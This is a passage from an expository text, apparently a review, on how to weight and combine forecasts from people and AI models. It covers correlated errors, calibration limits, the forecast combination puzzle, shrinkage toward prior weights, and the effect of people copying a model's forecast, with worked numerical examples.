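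The weights explain the earlier results. A judge who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand and two judges disagree, the decision always follows the judge with the larger weight. Two radiographers who are each right 70% of the time and agree have a combined weight of 1.69, which is enough to overrule a model with 80% accuracy but not one with 90%, whose weight is 2.20.

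Models usually produce a probability as well as an answer, which gives a single weaker judge much more scope to change the decision. If the model's probability is m, its odds are m/(1 − m). If a radiographer is right 70% of the time on both classes, a "yes" multiplies those odds by 7/3 and a "no" divides them by 7/3. A "no" lowers a model probability of 0.55 to 0.34, which reverses the decision, but lowers 0.90 only to 0.79. This radiographer can reverse the model's decision only when the model's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. For someone who is right 90% of the time, the range is 0.1 to 0.9.

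The model's overall accuracy therefore matters less than how often it is unsure. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 on nine X-rays out of ten and 0.55 or 0.45 on the rest, and that these probabilities are accurate. Alone, the model is right 91% of the time. Following the radiographer on the uncertain X-rays raises this to 92.5%, although the radiographer is right only 70% of the time and could not have improved the result if the model had given only yes-or-no answers.

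That gain depends on the radiographer still being right 70% of the time on the X-rays that are difficult for the model. If blurred images make both of them less accurate, the radiographer may be right on only 55% of those cases, and the gain disappears. Average accuracy over all X-rays would not reveal this.

People can report their confidence too. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* notes that a majority vote is of little use to a pair because ties are common. But two people can compare how sure they are. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested a rule that always takes the more confident answer. In their experiment, 29 pairs of men judged which of two brief displays contained a pattern with slightly higher contrast. Each man answered alone and marked his confidence before seeing his partner's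 response.

The rule did better than the better member of the pair when the weaker member's sensitivity to contrast was more than about 60% of the better member's. Below that, it did worse. When their abilities differed, pairs who made their own joint decisions did better than the rule. They also tended to side with the partner whose confidence better predicted whether he was right. Confidence helps only if a given level of it means roughly the same thing from both judges, or if someone corrects for the difference.

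### How shared mistakes weaken agreement

The log-odds rule treats each vote as independent evidence, so it can badly overstate the evidence when judges share mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. The table applies these rates to 100,000 people, with two further rows for detectors that share mistakes.

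| Result | People with the disease | People without it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| Both flag, second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| Both flag, flags always coincide | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |

If treatment makes sense only above a probability of 50%, neither detector is useful alone, because most of the people it flags are healthy. If their errors are independent, treating only people flagged by both reaches 49 of the 100 patients, with about 10 false alarms. Two detectors can therefore be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. But if they always flag the same people, the second detector adds nothing, and the probability that a flagged person is ill stays at 6.5%.

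Even slight dependence between the detectors' errors can remove the benefit. With independent errors, the second detector repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms. If it repeats more than 4.9% of them, two flags no longer bring the probability above 50%. At that point the correlation between the two detectors' flags among healthy people is only 0.04. The difference would be easy to miss in a trial on 10,000 healthy people, where the first detector would produce about 100 false alarms and the second would repeat about one of them if the errors were independent, or about five at the 4.9% threshold.

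The example is extreme because the disease is so rare. Steyvers and colleagues derived a more general bound on how correlated a person's and a classifier's judgments can be before combining them stops helping.

Sometimes there is no joint record. A health agency might know from one study how often each of two diseases causes a cough and from another how often each causes a fever, without knowing how often the symptoms occur together. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) analyse this case in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*. They look for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, whatever the correlation. With two possible states of the world and two actions, that strategy is to use the best single source and ignore the rest.

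In their example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient has a value of 30, and treating a flu patient has a value of −20. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone with a cough has an average value of 8.5 across all patients, and treating everyone without a fever has an average value of 6.5.

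If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the agency could raise the payoff by 0.25, to 8.75, by treating patients with neither symptom as well as everyone with a cough. But under the least favourable correlation, the patients with neither symptom all have flu, and treating them would lower the payoff by 1.0, to 7.5.

This is a cautious standard, and someone with even a rough idea of the correlation could reasonably choose differently. The conclusion also changes when there is more than one decision to make, because a judge who is worse on one decision may still be the best available for another. If the agency can separately give a flu treatment with the mirror-image payoffs, its best guarantee is 17, which it gets by using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment. Relying on either symptom for both decisions guarantees 15.

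### What calibrated probabilities cannot guarantee

Judges who know how reliable they are may still be unable to combine their answers safely without a joint record. A judge is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the answer turns out to be yes, so that 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% are yes. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) examines what a fixed rule can guarantee when it must answer yes or no from calibrated probabilities alone.

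They look for a much weaker guarantee than complementarity. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge whenever all the judges are calibrated. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same judge, except possibly when another judge is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge are all unreliable in this sense.

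The table shows how this can happen, using invented figures and the method from their proof. In it, a model and a person each give probabilities for 34 cases.

| Number of cases | True answer | Model's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | No | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
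| 2 | No | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 12 | No | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both are calibrated. For example, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to five cases, and three of them are yes. If each answers yes whenever its probability is above 0.5, each makes five mistakes. The average of the two probabilities is below 0.5 in every case, so using it always gives no, which is wrong six times. Following the more confident of the two gives the same six mistakes.

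Yet the average is the better forecast, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.106 for both the model and the person. Its decisions are worse than the model's because averaging corrects two and spoils three. Averaging also improves the Brier score by raising the model's 0.2 to 0.4 in three cases where the true answer is yes, but 0.4 still leads to a "no". Peng and colleagues note that averaging does satisfy their reliability standard under squared error.

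Together, the two judges' probabilities are enough to get every case right. If one judge gives 0.6 and the other gives 0.2, the answer is always yes, and for every other combination it is no. But only someone with a record of both sets of probabilities and the outcomes could discover this. The person's 0.2 is correct on average over 15 cases, but far too low for the three where the model gives 0.6. Calibration is measured for each judge separately, so it can't show how reliable a judge is when the other one disagrees.

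The same problem can affect a probability of 0.95, but not a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because a calibrated judge who is certain is always right. The theorem therefore has an exception, in which one judge makes all the decisions and another steps in only to correct obvious errors, as when technology settles line calls in tennis. A radiographer could do the same for a model that reports a fracture in an X-ray of the wrong arm. The guarantee holds only if the person is never wrong when certain, a condition that is hard to meet.

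The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every situation. It does not show that averaging usually fails, or how often real judges resemble the ones in the table. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions behind successful methods of combining predictions: independence between the judges, and data on how their predictions and the outcomes are related. They favour collecting the data because nobody can ensure that a person and an algorithm make independent errors.

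### When a rule wrongly assumes independence

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a combination rule assumes independence that may not exist. The rule, by Kerrigan and colleagues, extends the log-odds method to any number of classes. It multiplies a classifier's probabilities by the rates at which a person gives each answer for each true class. Those rates come from the person's past answers, so the rule doesn't need a record of the person and the classifier judging the same cases.

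The rule works as intended if the classifier and the person are conditionally independent. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it goes wrong when the classifier already gives the correct probability for everything in an image and the person sees only the same image. Suppose 0.55 is the correct probability of a fracture given all that the X-ray shows, and a radiographer with no other information says "no". That answer adds no information, so the probability should stay at 0.55, but the rule lowers it to 0.34 and reverses the decision. In such cases the combined answer is right 45% of the time, compared with 55% for the model alone.

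Making the classifier's probabilities more accurate should reliably improve the combination if the person and the classifier use different information, but not if they use the same information, because there is more double counting. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the same-information case with 28,997 classifications of everyday images by 145 people, adjusting a classifier's confidence up and down. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination.

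For the second case they used images of skin lesions and simulated the people with statistical models. When the simulated person had only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated version of the classifier. When the simulated person was a copy of the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. Real doctors' information would overlap with the classifier's less neatly than in these simulations, so the results support the explanation but don't show how large the problem is in a clinic.

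A combination fitted to cases that both judges have assessed can avoid the double counting, because it can learn to ignore a vote that adds no information. It still loses information if the person answers only yes or no without saying how confident they are, because a confident "no" and a hesitant one look the same.

An alternative is to send each case to whichever judge is likely to do better on it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this is harder when the person has information that the system assigning the cases can't see. A patient may have told the radiographer exactly where it hurts, which would make the radiographer the better judge of that X-ray, but the system wouldn't know this. Combining the two answers avoids the problem, because the radiographer's answer already reflects what the patient said.

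## Choosing weights from a short or missing track record

The weighting rules so far assume that each forecaster's accuracy and the relationship between their errors are known. In practice, we have to estimate both from past cases. A company that combines its sales managers' forecasts with those of a new model may have only a dozen months of forecasts from both, or none. A badly estimated weight can add more error than combining the forecasts removes.

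### The forecast combination puzzle

A simple average of forecasts is often more accurate than a combination weighted by past errors, although in theory the weighted combination should do at least as well. Bates and Granger noticed this in 1969, and many later studies found the same. James Stock and Mark Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after testing many ways of forecasting output growth in seven countries.

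Elliott measured how often a simple average beats calculated weights, using every group of three forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common. For each group, Elliott calculated weights from the first two thirds of the record and tested them on the last third. The simple average did better in 64% of the 9,015 groups. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, repeated the exercise with groups that had more than 40 quarters in common, and the average did better only about half the time. We would expect this drop if short records cause the puzzle, although the two samples cover different years.

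### What an estimated weight costs

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of cases. The algebra for two forecasts shows how this works. If w* is the best weight on the weaker forecast and someone uses w instead, the combined MSE exceeds its minimum by

(w − w*)² × variance of the disagreement between the forecasts.

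An equal average misses w* by a fixed amount. An estimated weight misses by a different amount in each sample, and if it is right on average, its expected squared miss is its variance. Claeskens and colleagues show that randomness in the weights therefore adds this term to the variance of the combined forecast:

variance of the estimated weight × variance of the disagreement.

The puzzle appears when estimating the weight adds more error than using one half. The formula holds when the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts. If the two are related, the combined forecast can also be biased, even when both components are unbiased.

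Elliott and Liao give the size of the cost under ideal conditions, in which error variances and correlations never change. With two forecasts and T past cases, estimating the weight adds about 1/T of the lowest possible MSE. With m forecasts it adds (m − 1)/T. For two forecasts, estimated weights therefore match a rival method when

T = lowest possible MSE / (rival's MSE − lowest possible MSE).

The table applies this to several pairs of forecasters.

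| Error standard deviations | Error correlation | Lowest possible MSE | MSE of equal average | Cases needed to match equal average | Cases needed to match stronger forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.5 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 82 | 4 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.3 | 87.1 | 103.8 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.5 | 96.4 | 118.8 | 4 | 27 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.6 | 99.3 | 126.3 | 4 | 144 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 155.0 | 2 | 23 |

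These are minimums. Normally distributed errors add about two cases to each figure, and unstable error patterns add more.

In the first row, the forecasters are almost equally accurate and the average is only 1% worse than ideal, so estimated weights need about 82 cases to match it. In the other rows, estimated weights beat the average after a handful of cases, but the average there is worse than the stronger forecast alone. Estimated weights need many more cases to beat the stronger forecast when the correlation is close to the point where the weaker one no longer improves the combined forecast.

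A combined forecast with estimated weights needs only a quarter as many cases to match the stronger forecast as the encompassing test needs to give a clear result. When the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 15 and a correlation of 0.5, those numbers are about 27 and 108. Someone who waits for a statistically significant result will therefore sometimes discard a forecaster who would already have helped on average. Even with 108 cases, estimation error removes a quarter of the possible gain.

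A simulation by Claeskens and colleagues fits this pattern. They generated artificial series in which each value depended on the previous two, and combined a forecast based only on the latest value with one based only on the value before it. They estimated each weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimated weights gave an MSE 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When their accuracy differed most, estimated weights reduced the MSE by 16%, from 2.71 to 2.28.

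That last result is less impressive when compared with the stronger forecast alone, which has an MSE of 2.32 according to the formulas for the simulated series. Combining the forecasts with estimated weights lowered the MSE by a little over 1%, while the best weights would have lowered it by almost 5%.

### Why a large accuracy gap changes the advice

Equal weights are safe between similar forecasters because there is little to gain from other weights. Elliott calculated how much worse a simple average can be than the best weights when forecasters are equally accurate and neither the error correlations nor the best weights are negative. The maximum is zero for two forecasters, 11% for three and 25% for four. The 11% requires two of the three to have uncorrelated errors, and it falls below 6% if their correlation is 0.3. Wallis (2011) writes in *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* that,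 for similar forecasters, the squared bias from imposing equal weights is smaller than the variance from estimating them.

Irreducible noise can make estimating weights pointless even when the best weights are far from equal. Elliott simulated three forecasters whose private errors had variances of 1, 5 and 5, so the best weight for the first was 0.75. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the simple average had an MSE 26% higher than the combination with estimated weights. When the standard deviation was 4, the simple average did slightly better, even though the best weight for the first forecaster was still 0.75.

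In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) argue that much of the reputation of simple averages comes from the forecasts researchers choose to combine. Professional forecasters test their methods before publishing, and economists discard poor models before comparing ways to combine the rest, so the remaining forecasts should get roughly equal weights. When Qian and colleagues added a useless forecast to two informative ones, the simple average became less accurate. It also became less accurate when they instead added a copy of one of the two, because that forecast then got two thirds of the weight. A method that weighted forecasts by their past accuracy was almost unaffected.

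A hospital or a sales department pairs whichever staff it has with whichever model it buys, without screening them in this way, so the model may be far more accurate. If it is, the stronger predictor alone is a better default than the average, and the weaker one should get weight only if past cases support it.

As a compromise, Smith and Wallis suggest estimating the size of each forecaster's errors but ignoring the correlation between them. Each forecast then gets a weight inversely proportional to its MSE, which makes the weights much more stable. With standard deviations of 10 and 15, the weaker forecast gets a weight of 0.31. If the correlation is 0.3, the combined forecast has an MSE of 88, close to the minimum of 87. But the rule gives every forecast some weight, however strongly its errors correlate with the others'. Above a correlation of about 0.48, the stronger forecast in this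 pair would have a lower MSE alone than in the combination.

Qian and colleagues use different methods for matching the best available forecaster, without knowing in advance who that is, and for beating all of the forecasters. Beating them all requires more data, and it is impossible if one forecaster already uses everything useful that the others know. Their solution treats the simple average, a regression-based combination and a method that follows the best past performers as three competing forecasts, and moves weight toward whichever has been the most accurate. In their simulations, it stayed close to the regression when the data were informative and close to the simple average when they were not.

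### Shrinking the estimate toward a prior weight

A forecaster with a short record can also mix the estimated weight with a preset weight, which statisticians call shrinkage. Clemen and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version in 1986, and Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed two more in 1990 that pull regression weights toward equality. Moving the estimate halfway to the preset weight cuts its variance to a quarter, but adds a bias if the preset weight is wrong.

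For the pair with error standard deviations of 10 and 15 and a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the weaker forecast is 0.23. An estimate of that weight from about ten cases has a standard error of around 0.2. The table shows the expected MSE with and without shrinkage.

| Weight on the weaker forecast | Expected MSE |
|---|---|
| None (stronger forecast alone) | 100 |
| Estimated weight | 96.5 |
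| Halfway from the estimate to 0.5 | 93.6 |
| Halfway from the estimate to 0 | 92.7 |
| Halfway from the estimate to 0.2 | 89.5 |
| Best weight, if known | 87.1 |

Shrinking toward any of the three values helps here, even 0.5, which would be a bad choice on its own. A prior of 0.2 helps most. Such a prior might come from other teams' records of similar people paired with similar models, so those records can help more than a few extra months of one's own.

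The choice of prior matters more as the record grows, because the estimated weights are then more accurate without shrinkage. Elliott and Liao simulated three forecasters with 100 past cases, where the best combination was to average two and drop the third. Shrinking toward the average of all three gave an MSE of 1.553, barely better than the 1.555 of that average itself. Unshrunk weights gave 1.530. Averaging whichever subset's average had performed best in the past gave 1.513, close to the minimum of 1.5.

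*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial series for which the right weights are known. The network can then choose weights for a real series without learning them from that series' own short record. The two forecasts it combines come from standard statistical methods, whose behaviour is easy to simulate. Weighting a sales manager's forecasts this way would require a realistic simulation of the manager's errors.

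### Errors that persist from one period to the next

The case counts above assume that each case adds new information. If a forecaster who was too low last month is likely to be too low again this month, 30 months of data contain less information about the weights than 30 unrelated cases would. The most recent forecasts also can't inform the weights until their outcomes arrive, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out.

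Persistent errors can also help correct later forecasts. In their January 2026 paper, Liu and Vasnev test how adding half of the last error, as they did with the 1953 airline forecasts, affects the combination puzzle. They combined US unemployment forecasts from six regular participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and scored the results from 2006 to 2019.

| Method | MSE without correction | MSE after adding half of the last error |
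|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.156 | 0.080 |
| Estimated weights | 0.161 | 0.092 |

Without the correction, estimated weights were 3% worse than the average, which is the usual puzzle. The correction nearly halved both errors, so corrected estimated weights easily beat an uncorrected average, but the corrected average was better still. Estimating the weights and the correction together, which accounts for the persistence when choosing the weights, gave an error of 0.083, almost as low as the corrected average's. For these forecasts, correcting the combined error mattered far more than choosing the weights.

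The correction can make forecasts worse after a shock, because it carries one extreme error into the next forecast. Liu and Vasnev found that adding half of the last error to unemployment forecasts from 1969 to 2025 reduced the typical error (the square root of the MSE) by 14% excluding 2020–2022, but increased it by 16% including those years. The correction also needs cases that follow one another in time, with each outcome known before the next forecast. A radiologist's error on one patient's scan, for example, normally doesn't help predict the error on the next patient's.

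### When nobody has scored the model

When a model or task is new, there may be no outcomes to compare the model's predictions with. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse what a person can safely do in that case. The person knows how reliable their own forecasts are and can ask the model for many predictions to compare with them, but doesn't know how closely the model's predictions follow the truth. A scientist could be in this position, since asking a language model to predict the results of many experiments costs far less than running them.

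Byun and Wilder look for a rule that uses the model's prediction and is never worse than ignoring it, at any level of model accuracy the person considers possible. It must also be better in at least one of those cases. For numerical forecasts judged by squared error, a rule that adds some positive fraction of the model's prediction to the person's own forecast meets this standard exactly when

worst-case shared error < model's minimum covariance with the truth × human's noise share.

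The shared error is the highest plausible value of the covariance that remains between the two sets of predictions once the truth is fixed. It differs slightly from the error covariance c, which is calculated by subtracting each forecast from the outcome. The minimum covariance with the truth is the lowest covariance between the model's predictions and the truth that the person considers possible. The human's noise share is the fraction of the variance in the person's forecasts that remains once the truth is fixed, which equals one minus the squared correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes.

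Adding a little of the model's prediction to the person's forecast helps if the model's prediction tends to be high when the person's forecast is too low. This is true when the model's predictions covary more with the truth than with the person's forecasts. The person can measure the covariance between the model's predictions and their own forecasts without any outcomes, so the guarantee depends on being confident that the model's covariance with the truth is larger.

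Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 100. The person's forecasts have a variance of 60 and an MSE of 40, so their noise share is 0.4. The model's predictions have a variance of 80, and the person is confident that those predictions have a covariance of at least 50 with the outcomes. The right-hand side of the condition is then 20. The guaranteed reduction in MSE is the squared difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

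| Worst-case shared error | Guaranteed reduction in the person's MSE of 40 |
|---|---|
| −10 | 11.3 |
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 or more | None |

If the shared error is zero or negative, the left-hand side is at most zero, so the condition holds as long as the model is at least slightly informative and the person's forecasts are imperfect. If the shared error is positive, the person has to believe the model is more informative than that, or be less reliable themselves. In Byun and Wilder's simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, their rule beat the person alone only when the person's signal was noisier than the model's.

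The guarantee fails because the person no longer knows whether to give the model's prediction a positive or negative weight. Suppose the model's predictions have a covariance of 55 with the person's forecasts. The weight should be positive if the model's covariance with the truth is 60, but negative if it is 50. Any fixed weight other than zero makes the forecast worse in one of these cases. If the person knew which case applied, they could choose the right sign and improve the forecast. A model of known reliability therefore helps unless its predictions add nothing to the person's own. Byun and Wilder measured positive correlations between the errors of people and language models, so this problem matters in practice.

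The analysis also covers yes-or-no investment decisions, where the rule overrides the person only if even a pessimistic reading of the model's prediction supports doing so. The same inequality ensures that this rule does at least as well as the person on average.

Their benchmark throughout is the person alone, which is easier to beat than the better of the person and the model. In the example with a worst-case shared error of 10, the safe rule adds one eighth of the model's prediction (measured from its average) to the person's forecast. If the model's covariance with the truth turned out to be 80, the rule would improve the person's forecast, as guaranteed, reducing its MSE from 40 to about 31, but the model alone would have an MSE of 20.

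## How shared evidence and copying the model affect a combination

A person's errors can resemble a model's because both worked from the same evidence, or because the person saw the model's forecast and moved toward it. The record of answers and outcomes can be identical in both cases. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, gives an example in which one AI agent proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question and another reviews it. Each is right 90% of the time on its own. If both agents draw on a single source of error on 80% of tasks and the reviewer never copies, they disagree on 3.6% of tasks. They disagree equally often if their errors are independent but the reviewer copies the proposed answer 80% of the time. If the reviewer had to answer before seeing the proposal, disagreement would stay at 3.6% in the first case and rise to 18% in the second.

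### Predictions built from a common pool of cues

Amin and colleagues model shared evidence by treating each prediction as an average of cues. A cue is one piece of evidence, such as a test result, that equals the true value plus a random error. All cues are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The person averages one set of cues and the model averages another, and some cues may be in both sets. The overlap coefficient is the share of the model's cues that the person also has:

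λ = cues that both have / all the cues the model has.

Suppose a single cue has an MSE of 9,000. A model that averages 90 cues then has an MSE of 100, and a person who averages 40 has an MSE of 225, which match the error standard deviations of 10 and 15 in the earlier example. The table shows what happens as the model and the person share more cues.

| Shared cues | Overlap coefficient λ | Error correlation ρ | MSE of best combination of the two forecasts | MSE of averaging every distinct cue |
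|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 87 | 80 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 96 | 90 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the model has all 40 of the person's cues and the correlation reaches 2/3, where the weaker forecast's best weight is zero. Shared cues alone can't raise the correlation any higher. In this framework, the person's forecast can therefore improve the combination as long as the person has at least one cue that the model lacks.

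The last column is lower than the one before it whenever the model has some, but not all, of the person's cues. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that this happens because a weight on a forecast applies to everything in it, so giving weight to the private part also gives weight to the shared part. With 18 shared cues, the best combination counts each shared cue about 2.5 times as heavily as each cue that only the person has. Collecting the person's evidence and adding it to the model's would reduce the MSE by 20, compared with 13 for combining the forecasts.

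### Why overlap may stay stable as models improve

Amin and colleagues divide the cues into those a model could access, such as medical records, and those it could not, such as some of what a doctor observes in the room. They assume that a better model uses more of the accessible cues and picks them at random. If the doctor has a fifth of the accessible cues, the doctor will also have about a fifth of those in any large random selection. λ then depends on the field of work and hardly at all on how good the model is.

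The error correlation can change even when the overlap is stable. The error covariance c equals λ times the person's MSE, so with λ at 0.2 and the person's MSE at 225, c is 45 however accurate the model becomes. If the model goes from 90 cues to 150, its MSE falls from 100 to 60 and the error correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.39. The gain from adding the person's forecast drops from 13 to about 1. It would reach zero at a model MSE of 45, when the model has 200 cues, including all 40 of the person's. If some of the person's cues are unavailable to the model, it runs out of new cues before then, and the person's forecast keeps a small positive weight.

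Amin and colleagues note that λ can change if the model gets new kinds of data or if people start paying attention to different things. A clinic that started giving its model recordings of consultations would probably raise λ. The random selection is also a strong assumption. Developers may start with the data that are easiest to record, and if doctors rely on the same data, λ would begin high and fall as the model improved. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real workplaces to future research.

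Two predictors' errors can be correlated even if they use none of the same cues, because different cues can be wrong together. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models two experts who each take a weighted average of correlated cues and add their own random error. The experts' judgments become more correlated when the cues are more correlated or more numerous, or when the experts weight them more similarly. More random error makes the judgments less correlated.

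Their formula is for judgments, but the same arithmetic works for errors. Suppose the errors of any two cues have a correlation of 0.3, and a person and a model each average five cues, with none in common. Their forecast errors then have a correlation of 0.68. With twenty cues each, it is 0.90. Averaging reduces the errors specific to single cues but leaves the error that all the cues share. A person who uses entirely different sources from the model may therefore still make much the same errors, for example if every source dates from before a sudden change in the market.

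### How many independent sources correlated ones are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlation reduces the value of consulting several sources. If J sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, together they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent sources. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two. At 0.8 the limit is 1.25. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low", and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, note that by this formula another correlated expert usually adds very little. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) arrives at the same limit of 1/ρ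 for experts who give probabilities.

The formula suggests that pairing a person with a model may improve a forecast more than adding another colleague. Suppose a company's sales managers each have an MSE of 225, with an error correlation of 0.6 between any two of them. Averaging ten managers gives an MSE of 144, and averaging more would never bring it below 135, so they can't match a model with an MSE of 100. But if the managers' errors are uncorrelated with the model's, combining the model with one manager gives an MSE of 69. Using the average of all ten managers instead lowers it only to 59, so most of the improvement comes from the first manager.

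Part of this limit may be irreducible noise, so a low number of equivalent sources does not always mean that the experts think alike.

### What constant copying does to the weights

Suppose a person forms a private forecast H, then sees the model's forecast A, and reports

R = (1 − α)H + αA.

Here α is the degree of copying, from 0 for someone who ignores the model to 1 for someone who repeats its forecast. Values around 0.6 are realistic. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people in a forecasting experiment gave weights of 0.65 and 0.55 to recommendations from two kinds of AI system.

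If a combination rule gives the report a weight of u and the model the rest, the combined forecast is

uR + (1 − u)A = A + u(1 − α)(H − A).

The private forecast ends up with a weight of u(1 − α). To give it the weight it would have had without copying, the rule sets u to that weight divided by 1 − α. The combined forecast is then always the same as if the person had never seen the model's forecast, so constant copying loses no information, whatever the correlation between the private errors.

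In the example with error standard deviations of 10 and 15 and uncorrelated private errors, copying with α = 0.6 raises the error correlation from 0 to 0.71. The best weight is 0.31 on the private forecast and 0.77 on the report, but the combined MSE is 69 in both cases. The higher correlation does not worsen the combination because copying also lowers the report's MSE to 72, below the model's 100.

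If there are past cases in which the person had seen the model's forecast, fitting the weights to those cases gives the right u without requiring α, and it takes no more cases than before. It would be a mistake to use weights fitted before the person had access to the model. Keeping the old weight of 0.31 would leave the private forecast with a weight of only 0.12 and give a combined MSE of 80.

A rule that forbids negative weights can also lose accuracy. With α = 0.8, the person has copied the model too much, and the best weights are 1.54 on the report and −0.54 on the model. A rule limited to weights between zero and one would use the report alone, which gives an MSE of 73.

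### When copying does lose information

Real reports also contain random error, such as rounding or a momentary lapse. Copying shrinks the private part of the report but not this noise. Dividing the report's weight by 1 − α then magnifies both, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 has the same effect at α = 0.6 as noise of 12.5 in the private forecast. This noise reduces the gain over the model alone from 31 to 29 without copying, and from 31 to 21 when α = 0.6. The table gives results for other values of α. The correlations and weights are calculated without noise.

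| Degree of copying α | Error correlation of report and model | Best weight on report | Best MSE without noise | Best MSE with noise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 69 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 69 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 69 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 69 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 3.08 | 69 | 96 |

At α = 1 the report is identical to the model's forecast, and the gain is zero even without noise.

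Copying also loses information if α changes from case to case and nobody records it. One weight then has to serve for every case, and it will be too small for some and too large for others. If the changes in α are unrelated to the errors, the best fixed weight keeps this share of the gain:

(average of 1 − α)² / average of (1 − α)².

If α is 0.4 in half the cases and 0.8 in the rest, 80% of the gain remains, so it falls from 31 to 25. If α is 0.2 in half the cases and 1 in the rest, only half of the gain remains, although α averages 0.6 in both examples.

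Varying α can help, though, if people copy more when they know less. Suppose the person's private error has a standard deviation of 5 in half the cases and about 20.6 in the other half, which gives the same overall MSE of 225. If they ignore the model in the cases they know well and copy it completely in the others, the combined forecast can reach an MSE of 60. A fixed weight on their private forecasts would give 69, because good and bad forecasts would get the same weight. People may not copy so selectively. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with an algorithm's using a constant weight, even when they know something the algorithm doesn't. That would use private information poorly, but a combination rule can undo this kind of copying most easily.

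With yes-or-no answers, copying replaces the private judgment instead of diluting it. Wang calculated the effect for four AI agents, each right 90% of the time, with slightly correlated errors. Three of them reviewed the fourth's answer, and the majority decided. When the reviewers did not copy, the majority was wrong 3.5% of the time. When each reviewer copied with a probability of 0.8, the majority was wrong 9.6% of the time, and the share of wrong answers that all three reviewers approved rose from 10% to 60%. Changing the weights can't fully correct this, because a copied approval looks the same as one the reviewer reached alone.

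People who see the model's forecast may also put less effort into their own. Suppose the person with 40 cues, none of them shared with the model, now checks only 20. The MSE of their private forecast doubles to 450, and the combined MSE rises from 69 to 82 even with the best weights, because reweighting can't replace evidence the person didn't collect.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse this problem for someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much further information is worth gathering. They judge the advice by the average payoff of the final decision, without counting any effort saved. If there are two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, advice never makes the decision worse on average, but with three states it can.

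In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor runs tests before deciding. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to better treatment. Chen and colleagues also show that wherever advice can do harm, there is a way to make it gradually more informative that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Their doctor interprets all the evidence correctly and weighs the downsides rationally, so the harm does not depend on laziness or misplaced trust.

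### How copying can improve a simple average

Copying can improve a later 50/50 average without anyone learning anything new. Wang shows this for a person who sees the model's forecast, reports (1 − α)H + αA, and then has that report averaged equally with the model's forecast. If the private errors are uncorrelated, the MSE of the average is

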